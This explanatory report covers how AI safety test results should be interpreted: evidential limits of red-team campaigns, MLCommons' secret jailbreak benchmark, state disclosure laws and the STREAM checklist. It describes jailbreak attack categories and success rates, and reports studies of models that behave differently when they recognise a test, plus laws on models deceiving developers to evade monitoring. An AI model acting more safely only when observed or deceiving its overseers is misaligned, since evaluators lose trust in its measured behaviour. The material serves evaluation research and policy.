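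Kaur defines a result's evidential ceiling as the most it can shift belief within a given testing budget. If a tester can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe when the harm rate in question is below about 14 in a million. Reformatting or combining the results does not raise the ceiling. A more sensitive judge can help, because it counts more answers as harmful and so raises the rate that the test has to detect. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, since nobody has reliable figures for such rates.

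Kaur also argues that benchmarks have some value. A test that finds no harmful answers always gives an upper limit on the harm rate for prompts like those tested. If the test used 520 independent prompts, the limit is 0.57% at 95% confidence. That allows up to about 5,700 harmful answers per million such requests, so reporting the limit is more informative than saying only that testers found nothing.

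A harmful answer can also count in a model's favour in this calculation. An unsafe model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so getting only one is evidence for the lower rate. But if the tester can reproduce that answer, it also proves that the model can give it, however many harmless answers the model gives. Much red teaming looks only for such examples, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt it from their conditions because it does not try to measure a rate.

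### Why a good campaign can beat a larger prompt set

The same formula applies to a campaign in which skilled testers adapt their attacks to the model's answers. The campaign's chances of finding harmful behaviour in an unsafe model and in an acceptable one take the place of the two harm rates. Kaur illustrates this with chances of 90% and 10%. If the campaign finds nothing, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. A fixed set with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

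The campaign is informative because it is much more likely to succeed against an unsafe model than an acceptable one. If it succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure would be 0.67 times as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one, and five separate failures would provide less evidence than one failure of the better campaign. A high attack success rate against a weak model is therefore little help in interpreting the attack's failure against another model.

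These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Testers can estimate the first by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Estimating the second requires a model known to be acceptable, which is harder to establish. A dataset that supports a claim of "no successful attacks" should include the results on both reference models, or at least an upper limit for the second percentage.

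### When many prompts amount to fewer trials

All of these calculations assume independent trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous answer, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed and no shared information. Counting each message as a trial would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

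Fixed prompts are not fully independent either, because many are variants of the same idea. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, which is fewer than the 299 needed to keep the chance of false certification under 5% at a harm rate of 1%. The correction is approximate, but a clean result is always weaker evidence when prompts are related. To apply the correction, a reader needs to know which prompts share a template, a parent prompt or an author.

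Several answers to one prompt are related in the same way. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five answers to each. The report counts four prompts with a harmful answer but does not state how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. That number would be the most informative about users' risk, because users receive individual answers.

### Models that recognise a test

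A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. If it is more careful during the test, the measured harm rate will be lower than the rate users experience, and adding similar prompts will only make the estimate of that wrong rate more precise. The trials are also not independent, because the model's inference that it is being tested affects many answers. A campaign calibrated on a reference model that did not recognise the test would also seem more informative than it is.

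Recognizing a test can lower or raise a model's compliance. It can raise compliance because the model sees no real consequences, according to Abdelnabi and Salem in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) added different framings to 200 HarmBench requests and sent them to 35 open-weight models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in one case. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect, so no single correction would suit every model.

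A model's remarks about being tested are an uncertain guide to how the test affects its behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. But when the researchers compared continuations with and without these remarks, keeping a remark about boundaries raised refusals by only about 4 points, and keeping one about ability made no significant difference. The remarks may mostly reflect a decision the model was already going to make.

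Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found a similar result in the model QwQ-32B. They fixed the activity of the neurons most closely linked to mentions of a test. The mentions almost disappeared and refusals fell, even in cases where the model would not have mentioned a test. The written mentions explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, and about half came from a refusal signal carried by the same neurons. If an experimenter suppresses test recognition and harmful answers increase, the intervention may therefore have weakened refusal directly. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the FAR.AI talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Suppressing features associated with fake or suspicious content reduced mentions of testing and increased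 misaligned behaviour.

Testers should keep the model's reasoning where they have access to it, because if the model mentions being tested, the result may not carry over to ordinary use. The absence of a mention is weaker evidence that the result will carry over. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add a certain kind of annotation to code more often in tests than in ordinary use. One model still showed a gap of 7 percentage points between the two settings after the researchers removed every detected mention of testing from its reasoning. Making the test realistic addresses the problem more directly. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a test environment whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

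### What better records can repair

If a dataset has a row for every try, a reader can turn a best-of-50 result into a single-try rate and compare it with another single-try rate. If it also includes the full answers and the policy behind each request, the reader can remove harmless requests and apply one judge to both sets of results. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs for the studies they criticised lacked this detail.

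Developers could publish much of the missing information with little effort. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the documents contained the information needed to correct for related prompts. Kaur proposes a form on which developers would report both numbers, the information needed for that correction, and which claim the test was large enough to support.

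Good documentation doesn't make a clean result on too few prompts strong evidence, nor does it make the prompts representative. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely than this comparison suggests. Without evidence linking the tested prompts to the requests a model will receive, a clean result cannot establish an upper limit on harm in use. For harms too rare for any practical test to detect, Kaur wants developers to state that clean results cannot certify the model and to name the other evidence they rely on.

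## A benchmark that keeps its attacks secret: MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, keeps the attack prompts in its jailbreak benchmark secret, unlike AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts are public. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the October release, which grades eight named systems without revealing which attacks they faced.

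### From seed prompts to attack prompts

The seed prompts come from AILuminate, MLCommons's ordinary safety benchmark, which has a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts and a private official set. The team ran the practice prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two, which showed that the prompts could lead to harm. It preferred prompts that most systems handled safely, because a jailbreak can only be tested against a safeguard that works. For each hazard, two people then picked 24 of the best 75 prompts, choosing short, clear requests that would be easy to transform. This produced 264 seed prompts across eleven hazards, from violent crime to defamation.

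The benchmark's twelve attacks come from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They cover all eight categories of a taxonomy that MLCommons (2026) released in February, which sorts single-message jailbreaks by how they work. For each attack, the team tried a range of settings on about 15 other prompts and three models, then kept the settings with the highest success rates. The results therefore describe well-tuned attacks, which can succeed far more often than the same attacks at average settings.

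The team left one of the twelve attacks out of the analysis because of a limitation in the judge. That attack was the only one in its category, so the published results cover eleven attacks in seven categories.

All eight systems are open-weight chat models. The team ranked candidates by downloads over the previous month, allowed each company one model per size class, and selected ten. Two became unavailable when the hosting service changed its catalogue. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are missing partly because the prompts must stay secret. MLCommons can control who stores the prompts when it tests an open-weight model, but a closed model's provider would receive them all. Providers' terms may also forbid adversarial testing.

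### From answers to a grade

Each system receives the seed prompts as written and again with the attacks applied, under the same settings. Every prompt starts a new conversation, and the system has no tools. A panel of language models then checks each answer for a refusal, decodes the answer if necessary, and gives it two scores from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures how far the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and enablement measures how much it helps someone carry it out.

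For nine of the hazards, an answer is unsafe if it scores 2 for either legitimization or enablement. For privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score counts. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it would score 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so it is unsafe, though a judge that checked only for refusal phrases might have marked it safe.

The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap, which is the share of safe answers to plain seed prompts minus the share of safe answers to attack prompts. Across all systems and hazards, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the gap is

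(100% − 11.08%) − (100% − 18.65%) = 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points.

Reporting only the attack success rate would have given 18.65% and left out that the systems gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the prompts without any jailbreak. The benchmark counts each answer to an attacked prompt separately, so using eleven attacks does not inflate the rate as best-of-50 counting would.

The grade compares a system's unsafe rate with that of a reference system, the second-best of the smaller models on plain prompts. A system is "very good" if its rate is at most half the reference rate, "good" if it is below 1.5 times, "fair" if it is below three times and "poor" if it is three times or more. "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference rate. If the reference rate were 10%, a system that gave unsafe answers to 12% of plain prompts would be "good", but if its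 rate rose to 35% under attack, it would be "poor" there. A different reference system could change the grades even if the graded systems stayed the same.

### Results, including systems that did better under attack

| Hazard | Unsafe answers, plain prompts | Unsafe answers, attack prompts | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
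| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The attacks removed most of the difference in refusal rates between hazards. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks can overcome more refusals among the requests that systems normally refuse most reliably. Role-play and template attacks had the highest average success rate, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, at 32.8%. Attacks that only altered the spelling or encoding of the request succeeded much less often.

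The overall gap is 7.57 points, but it differs widely between systems. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. If every system counts equally, the five large ones must average (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5, or about −0.5 points. This comparison by size covers only eight systems, and one of them is close to the boundary. Gemma 4 31B counts as large, but the smaller class includes models with up to 31 billion parameters, though its exact count may be slightly higher. Since its gap is negative, moving it to the smaller class would noticeably reduce that class's average.

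In version 0.5 of the benchmark, from October 2025, the gap for text systems was 19.8 points. MLCommons reported then that none of 39 models scored as well under attack as in the ordinary safety test. The fall to 7.57 points is not evidence that models have become safer, because the systems, seed prompts, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

Three large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps: they gave a smaller share of unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer four possible explanations. A system may misinterpret a disguised request and give a harmless answer as a result. The judge may misinterpret a disguised answer and miss the harm in it. A system may also detect the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains, including harmless requests. Or the system's safeguards may be robust. The published results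 don't show which of these explanations apply.

Chance could account for some of the smaller gaps. Each system answered 264 plain prompts. At an unsafe rate of 11%, a sample of that size has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way, even with a perfect judge and randomly chosen prompts. GPT-OSS 120B's gap of 3.3 points is within that margin.

### How often the judge was wrong

To check the judge, the team collected 859 answers from 12 systems, using 15 seed prompts and ten attacks. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers. Their agreement was high on whether an answer was unsafe (0.88), but lower on legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). One person labelled the other 819. The set contains no examples of two attacks that the team added later.

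The judge passed 16.4% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they had labelled safe. Maple and colleagues, who preferred false alarms to missed harm, describe this as the best balance among the candidates they tried. They acknowledge that the error is well above their target.

These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark's own answers. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers and 83.6% of unsafe ones, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, even if every one of them had been safe. It flagged 18.65% of the attacked answers. The correction formula from the previous section gives an impossible result:

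(18.65% − 37.9%) / (83.6% − 37.9%) = −42%.

The labelled answers must therefore have been harder to judge than the benchmark's answers, perhaps because fewer of them were plain refusals. Maple and colleagues note that errors may differ between attacks, hazards and systems, but they do not explain this mismatch. Without an error rate that applies to the benchmark's answers, readers cannot correct either headline percentage.

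The effect on the Resilience Gap is also uncertain. If the judge made errors at the same rate on answers to plain and attacked prompts, the measured gap would be too small, because random errors shrink the difference between the two. But Maple and colleagues say answers to attacked prompts are harder to judge. If the judge raises more false alarms on those answers, the measured gap could be too large. A similar rate of false alarms across hazards would also help explain why the hazards look so similar under attack.

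### What is public and what is sealed

MLCommons keeps the material in the right-hand column for authorised auditors and researchers.

| Part of the benchmark | Published | Withheld from the public and retained |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and settings | Names, providers, size classes and the selection procedure | Detailed test configurations and timestamps |
| Seed prompts | The practice set they come from, and how the team chose them | Which attacks the team applied to which seed |
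| Attacks | The taxonomy and general descriptions | Identities, attack prompts, templates, code and settings |
| Answers | None | All prompts and answers |
| Human labels | How many there are, and how well the labellers agreed | The labels themselves |
| Judge | Stages, rubric, rules for an unsafe answer, and measured error rates | Component models, their instructions, thresholds and the rules for combining their verdicts |
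| Results by system | Overall grade, Resilience Gap, and safe-answer rates before and after attack | Results for each hazard and each attack category |
| Pooled results | Rates for each hazard and attack category, averaged across systems | The individual scores behind them |

### Why MLCommons withholds them

One reason to keep the attack prompts secret is that publishing them would save attackers work. The danger is greater with open-weight models because nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded. The techniques are already known, so an attacker would probably gain most from the tuned settings and the record of which attack worked on which system.

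Developers could also train against a published test, which would raise their models' scores without necessarily making the models better at resisting new prompts. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, point out that if the judge is public, a developer could pass every answer through a copy of it, block the ones it flags and get a perfect score.

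McGregor and colleagues rated 26 benchmarks with a scoring system called BenchRisk. One of its five scales, longevity, concerns whether a benchmark will stay informative over time. On this scale, which runs from 0 to 100, AILuminate scored 75 and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52. The other 24 scored 28 or less, including Anthropic's public attack conversations from 2022, which scored 5.

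The longevity scores are expert estimates of how well a benchmark guards against listed problems, not measurements of how long it stayed useful, and a benchmark earns points for secrecy. McGregor and colleagues also compared how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI set, but they consider seven benchmarks far too few to draw a conclusion. Five of the eleven BenchRisk authors also worked on the MLCommons jailbreak paper, so the two papers are not independent support for keeping tests private.

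MLCommons's secrecy is incomplete because the seed prompts come from a public set. Training a model on them could have lowered the model's unsafe rate on the plain prompts, which might make its Resilience Gap larger. The next version is due to take its seeds from the private set.

Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible because nobody can withdraw a prompt or result once it is published. They judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, they weighed how severe and widespread the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it. They also asked whether the content has a lawful purpose, whether attackers lack mainly information or mainly materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

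These factors led to different plans for two of the gravest hazards. Attacks with indiscriminate weapons can be catastrophic, and a lack of specialised knowledge holds most attackers back, so MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all systems. Child sexual exploitation is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, but MLCommons expects to publish results for individual systems in future because child-safety experts advised that they would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

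MLCommons adopted a member organisation's proposal that results this sensitive should appear only with margins of error. Version 1.0 cannot meet that condition because the judge gives no measure of its own uncertainty, so any margin would cover only sampling error. With just 24 seed prompts per hazard, one changed verdict on a plain prompt would also move a system's unsafe rate for that hazard by more than 4 percentage points, and a system that answered all 24 safely could still have a true unsafe rate of nearly 12%. MLCommons therefore withheld individual systems' results for all eleven hazards. It still published each system's overall gap, although that gap is calculated from the same judge's verdicts.

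### Who can check the results

An outsider can check the arithmetic behind the rates for plain prompts, but not for attack prompts, because the paper does not give the number of answers to those. With 24 seed prompts and eight systems, each hazard has 192 answers to plain prompts. Every published rate for these prompts matches a whole number of unsafe answers out of 192, from 3 for violent crimes to 39 for sexual content. The counts for the eleven hazards add up to 234 unsafe answers out of 2,112, or 11.08%.

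Outsiders can also download the eight models and try other attacks from the same categories on the public practice prompts. They might find that Gemma 4 31B again does better under attack. But if they found the opposite, they could not tell whether the MLCommons result was wrong or their own attacks, settings and judge were too different from those MLCommons used.

The team excluded models that had helped create attacks from the systems under test, but discovered after the test that it had missed one. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight systems tested, had generated prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues calculate that removing this attack could lower the model's unsafe rate under attack, R, by at most (1 − R)/10. If R were 40%, it could fall by at most 6 percentage points. They say that the model's grade would stay the same.

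Readers can confirm the formula because the attack supplies about one eleventh of the model's attacked answers. But Qwen 2.5 7B was also one of the three models the team used to tune the attacks. The calculation leaves out any advantage this tuning gave the other ten attacks, and only someone with the sealed records could estimate that advantage.

An authorised reviewer could relabel the answers, recompute the grades and rerun the attacks on the same model files. The reviewer could also read the answers behind the negative gaps to separate confused replies from refusals and from harm that the judge missed. New human labels on a sample of the benchmark's own answers would provide the error rate that readers need.

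Maple and colleagues have reported only one review of the sealed material, in which an unnamed member organisation examined the attack implementations. They also consulted working-group members and outside experts about the preliminary results and the disclosure plan. Child-safety experts in Europe and North America reviewed the approach to the child-safety category. The paper mentions no outside review of the answers, human labels or scores, and does not explain how a researcher can become authorised.

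Maple and colleagues argue that verification should rest on retained evidence and independent review, not on a developer's word alone. MLCommons has retained the evidence for its benchmark, but most of the independent review hasn't happened yet. The paper also has a possible conflict of interest, since one of its authors works at Google DeepMind and Google made two of the eight systems.

An international standard may eventually cover such decisions. Maple and colleagues report that MLCommons joined other experts in advising the drafters of ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI, on how to disclose results responsibly. Singapore proposed the standard, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), and ISO lists it as under development. The standard's public summary covers red teaming and good documentation but does not mention disclosure.

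### How three other tests handle private material

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The company collects attacks through public contests, so some contestants know the attacks they contributed. Unlike MLCommons, it publishes individual systems' results on weapons. In November 2026 it reported that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. Customers and attackers can both use these results to compare models on a specific danger.

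FAR.AI, a research non-profit, goes further in naming weak systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For cyberattacks, the estimate was $24 with Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It published its taxonomy, its cost method and excerpts from real jailbreaks, but withheld some attacks. Outsiders who have only the excerpts cannot repeat the full test, although FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as a measure "anyone can check".

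The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test. Outsiders can examine the public evaluations, and developers can train on them. The index also lowers a model's score for refusing harmless requests. The Resilience Gap doesn't penalize such refusals, so a system can improve its gap by refusing every prompt that looks like a jailbreak.

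## What company model reports disclose and what the law makes companies keep

MLCommons could choose what to publish about its jailbreak benchmark, but California now requires the companies that build the largest AI models to publish information about their risk assessments with each new model. New York will require the same from January 2027. Companies can meet this requirement with a model report (also called a system card), which describes a model's tests and risks. Neither state requires companies to publish their red-team records, and New York dropped a requirement to keep such records before it could affect what companies did.

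### What California and New York make companies publish

The online legal archive AGORA reproduces the text of California's law, SB 53, in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of SB 53. The RAISE Act's final version is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both laws cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

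Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. Smaller developers must give a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, none of which concerns testing. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their own published safety framework.

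A summary can be very short. Suppose a large developer sends its model 500 attack prompts about biological weapons and counts 470 refusals. Both laws call for a summary of this assessment and its result, but do not mention the prompts, the transcripts, the judge, the number of tries or the model build tested. California said developers were "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice in these disclosures.

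The laws also leave out most of the harms that public attack collections cover. Their reporting duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Providing information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form does not count. These provisions therefore don't require a developer to report on tests for harassment, which HarmBench includes, or defamation, which AILuminate includes.

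Red-team findings are also unlikely to reach the state as incident reports. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but both laws exempt deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The other reportable incidents all involve actual harm. Developers also do not have to publish anything when they give a model to outside testers before release, because the laws do not treat access for evaluation as deployment.

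Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. As worded, the duty to keep information applies to material that a developer removed from a document it published. A developer that summarizes a red-team campaign in two sentences and never puts the transcripts in the document has redacted nothing, so it seems free to delete the transcripts.

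Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. To show that a published refusal rate was false, an investigator would need the model's answers and the labels used to calculate it, but neither law imposes a general duty on developers to keep them.

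### The record-keeping duty that New York repealed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their risk assessments, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They had to keep this information for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. AGORA reproduces this version in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

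The record-keeping duty would have covered many of the fields in a red-team record, such as the model version, the settings and the scoring rules. But it applied only "as and when reasonably possible", and it did not require developers to show the records to anyone. Under the law, state officials could demand a company's safety protocol, which described its testing procedures, but not its test records.

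Hochul had meanwhile negotiated changes with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. The amendment replaced the whole article and removed the duty to keep replicable test records.

| Subject | Version signed in December 2025 | Amended version, in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
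| Test records | Keep enough detail for others to replicate the procedure | No equivalent duty |
| Retention period | Deployment plus five years, for test records and the unredacted safety protocol | Five years, for information redacted from published documents |
| Published test results | None required | Summaries of results from large developers |
| Information for the state | The safety protocol, on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | Regular summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models |
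| Misleading statements | Bans knowing falsehoods and materially misleading statements or omissions | Bans materially false or misleading statements, with a good-faith exception |
| Unsafe release | Bans deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

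The amendment took more from auditors than it gave to readers, although the December version did not require companies to publish any test results. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027 and withdraws it in 2031. The December version would have required the developer to keep the test records until 2036. The amended version requires it to keep only what it redacted, for five years. The law does not specify when that period starts, but if it starts at publication, the developer could delete the redacted material in 2032. By then nobody outside the company could query the model to repeat the test.

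New York could still bring the duty back without new legislation. The amended law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may impose its own security and confidentiality protocols.

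The auditor therefore sees more than the public does, but checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework, not whether the model is safe. If the company commits in its framework to running a jailbreak test before each release, an auditor can check that it ran one. The auditor may never examine whether the judge mislabelled a third of the answers, unless the company also committed to checking the judge. An auditor also cannot inspect transcripts that the company has already deleted.

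California passed two auditing laws in September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits from that date. Both define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

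Nine days after signing these laws, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state officials whether California should go further. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave them until 16 November to advise on several possible changes, including independent verification of the transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file. Another option was to place verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to conduct periodic audits. A third was to widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover more cases in which developers lose control of a model. The order also set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for publishing the procedures for organisations to apply to become verifiers.

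*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's gradual approach. It argues that premature rules could entrench ineffective policies because AI changes quickly, but waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. The report accepts that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and assessment. Some contributors have since joined organizations with a direct interest in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives companies' incident reports.

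This approach is weakest on verification. Under SB 53, the state receives incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use, but an official who has only a summary cannot check the underlying test. Independent verification of transparency reports would help if the verifier could demand the records and the company had kept them.

### STREAM, a checklist for model reports

The laws don't specify what a good summary of a test contains. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) try to fill that gap with STREAM, a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. They developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It includes examples of good reporting and a three-page template.

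Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that measure whether a model knows enough to help someone misuse chemicals or pathogens. It does not cover red teaming, such as jailbreak tests, which measure whether an attacker can get past a model's safeguards. But reports on both kinds of test need many of the same details, and McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could fairly easily extend the standard to other dangers, such as cyberattacks.

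The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups. The table compares each group with the closest part of a red-team record.

| STREAM group | What the model report should state | Closest part of a red-team record |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger that the test concerns, the scores that would confirm or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer | Seed prompt and the rule that a harmful answer would break |
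| Test construction and grading | Number and type of questions, scoring method, who or what graded the answers, and how reliable the grading was | Judge, rubric and label |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, and the methods used to draw out the model's full ability | Model identifier, instructions, settings, tools and filters |
| Model performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | Number of attempts |
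| Baseline | Human scores, or another comparison and the reason for using it | Results for the plain seed prompts |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, forecasts, time allowed for review, and disagreements | None, since these concern the claim and not the test |

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by trying different instructions, giving it software tools, letting it work for longer or taking the best of several answers. A model may fail a question because it lacks the knowledge, because the testers asked badly or because a safeguard stopped it from answering. A low score after weak elicitation is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Similarly, the failure of a clumsy jailbreak doesn't show that the safeguards are good.

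A red-team version of STREAM would need more criteria. The current checklist covers how many times testers ran an evaluation, but not when an attacker stopped trying or which prompts came from the same idea. Readers would also need to know how skilled the attackers were and whether anyone changed labels after seeing the results.

STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test itself. A developer could satisfy every criterion by fully describing a useless benchmark, although readers could then tell from the description that it was useless. McCaslin and colleagues also caution that outsiders may be unable to replicate a result even from a very detailed report, because the model, questions or testing software may be private.

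Their case for a standard rests partly on examples from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug. These examples show that companies have misled the public with test results, but they don't show that AI developers have done so. A more ordinary danger is that developers will forget to include something, because they write model reports on tight commercial schedules, often with contributions from many internal teams and outside testers. A checklist makes such omissions less likely.

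### How three model reports scored in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of the most detailed model reports available with the STREAM standard. The reports, all from spring and early summer 2025, are OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers wrote them before STREAM came out, so the comparison shows what they chose to include without a checklist.

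For each chemical or biological benchmark in a report, the researchers marked every applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. A criterion was partially satisfied if the report gave a defined minimum of information, and fully satisfied if it also gave all or most of a longer list. Two of the three researchers assessed the OpenAI and Anthropic reports independently, then all three discussed the results and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Only one researcher made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time, but all three reviewed it. They then sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams and invited objections.

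The number of applicable criteria varies. Criteria about human graders, for example, don't apply to a multiple-choice test. The table shows the scores from Reed and colleagues' summary.

| Model report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partially satisfied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
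| Claude 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, on biology research skills (the report's best score) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and weapons-knowledge test (the report's best score, on both) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

These figures are generous because partly met criteria count the same as fully met ones. They also show that reporting quality varied within the o3 report, which disclosed considerably more about one test than about another.

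Each company published something that the others left out. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology results, but it left out human scores on that test, which OpenAI and Anthropic both gave. A developer that matched the best example in the three reports on every point would have satisfied 16 of 23 criteria at least partially, and eight of them fully. The total is 23 rather than 28, apparently because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

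No report even partially met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: a sample question from the test, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

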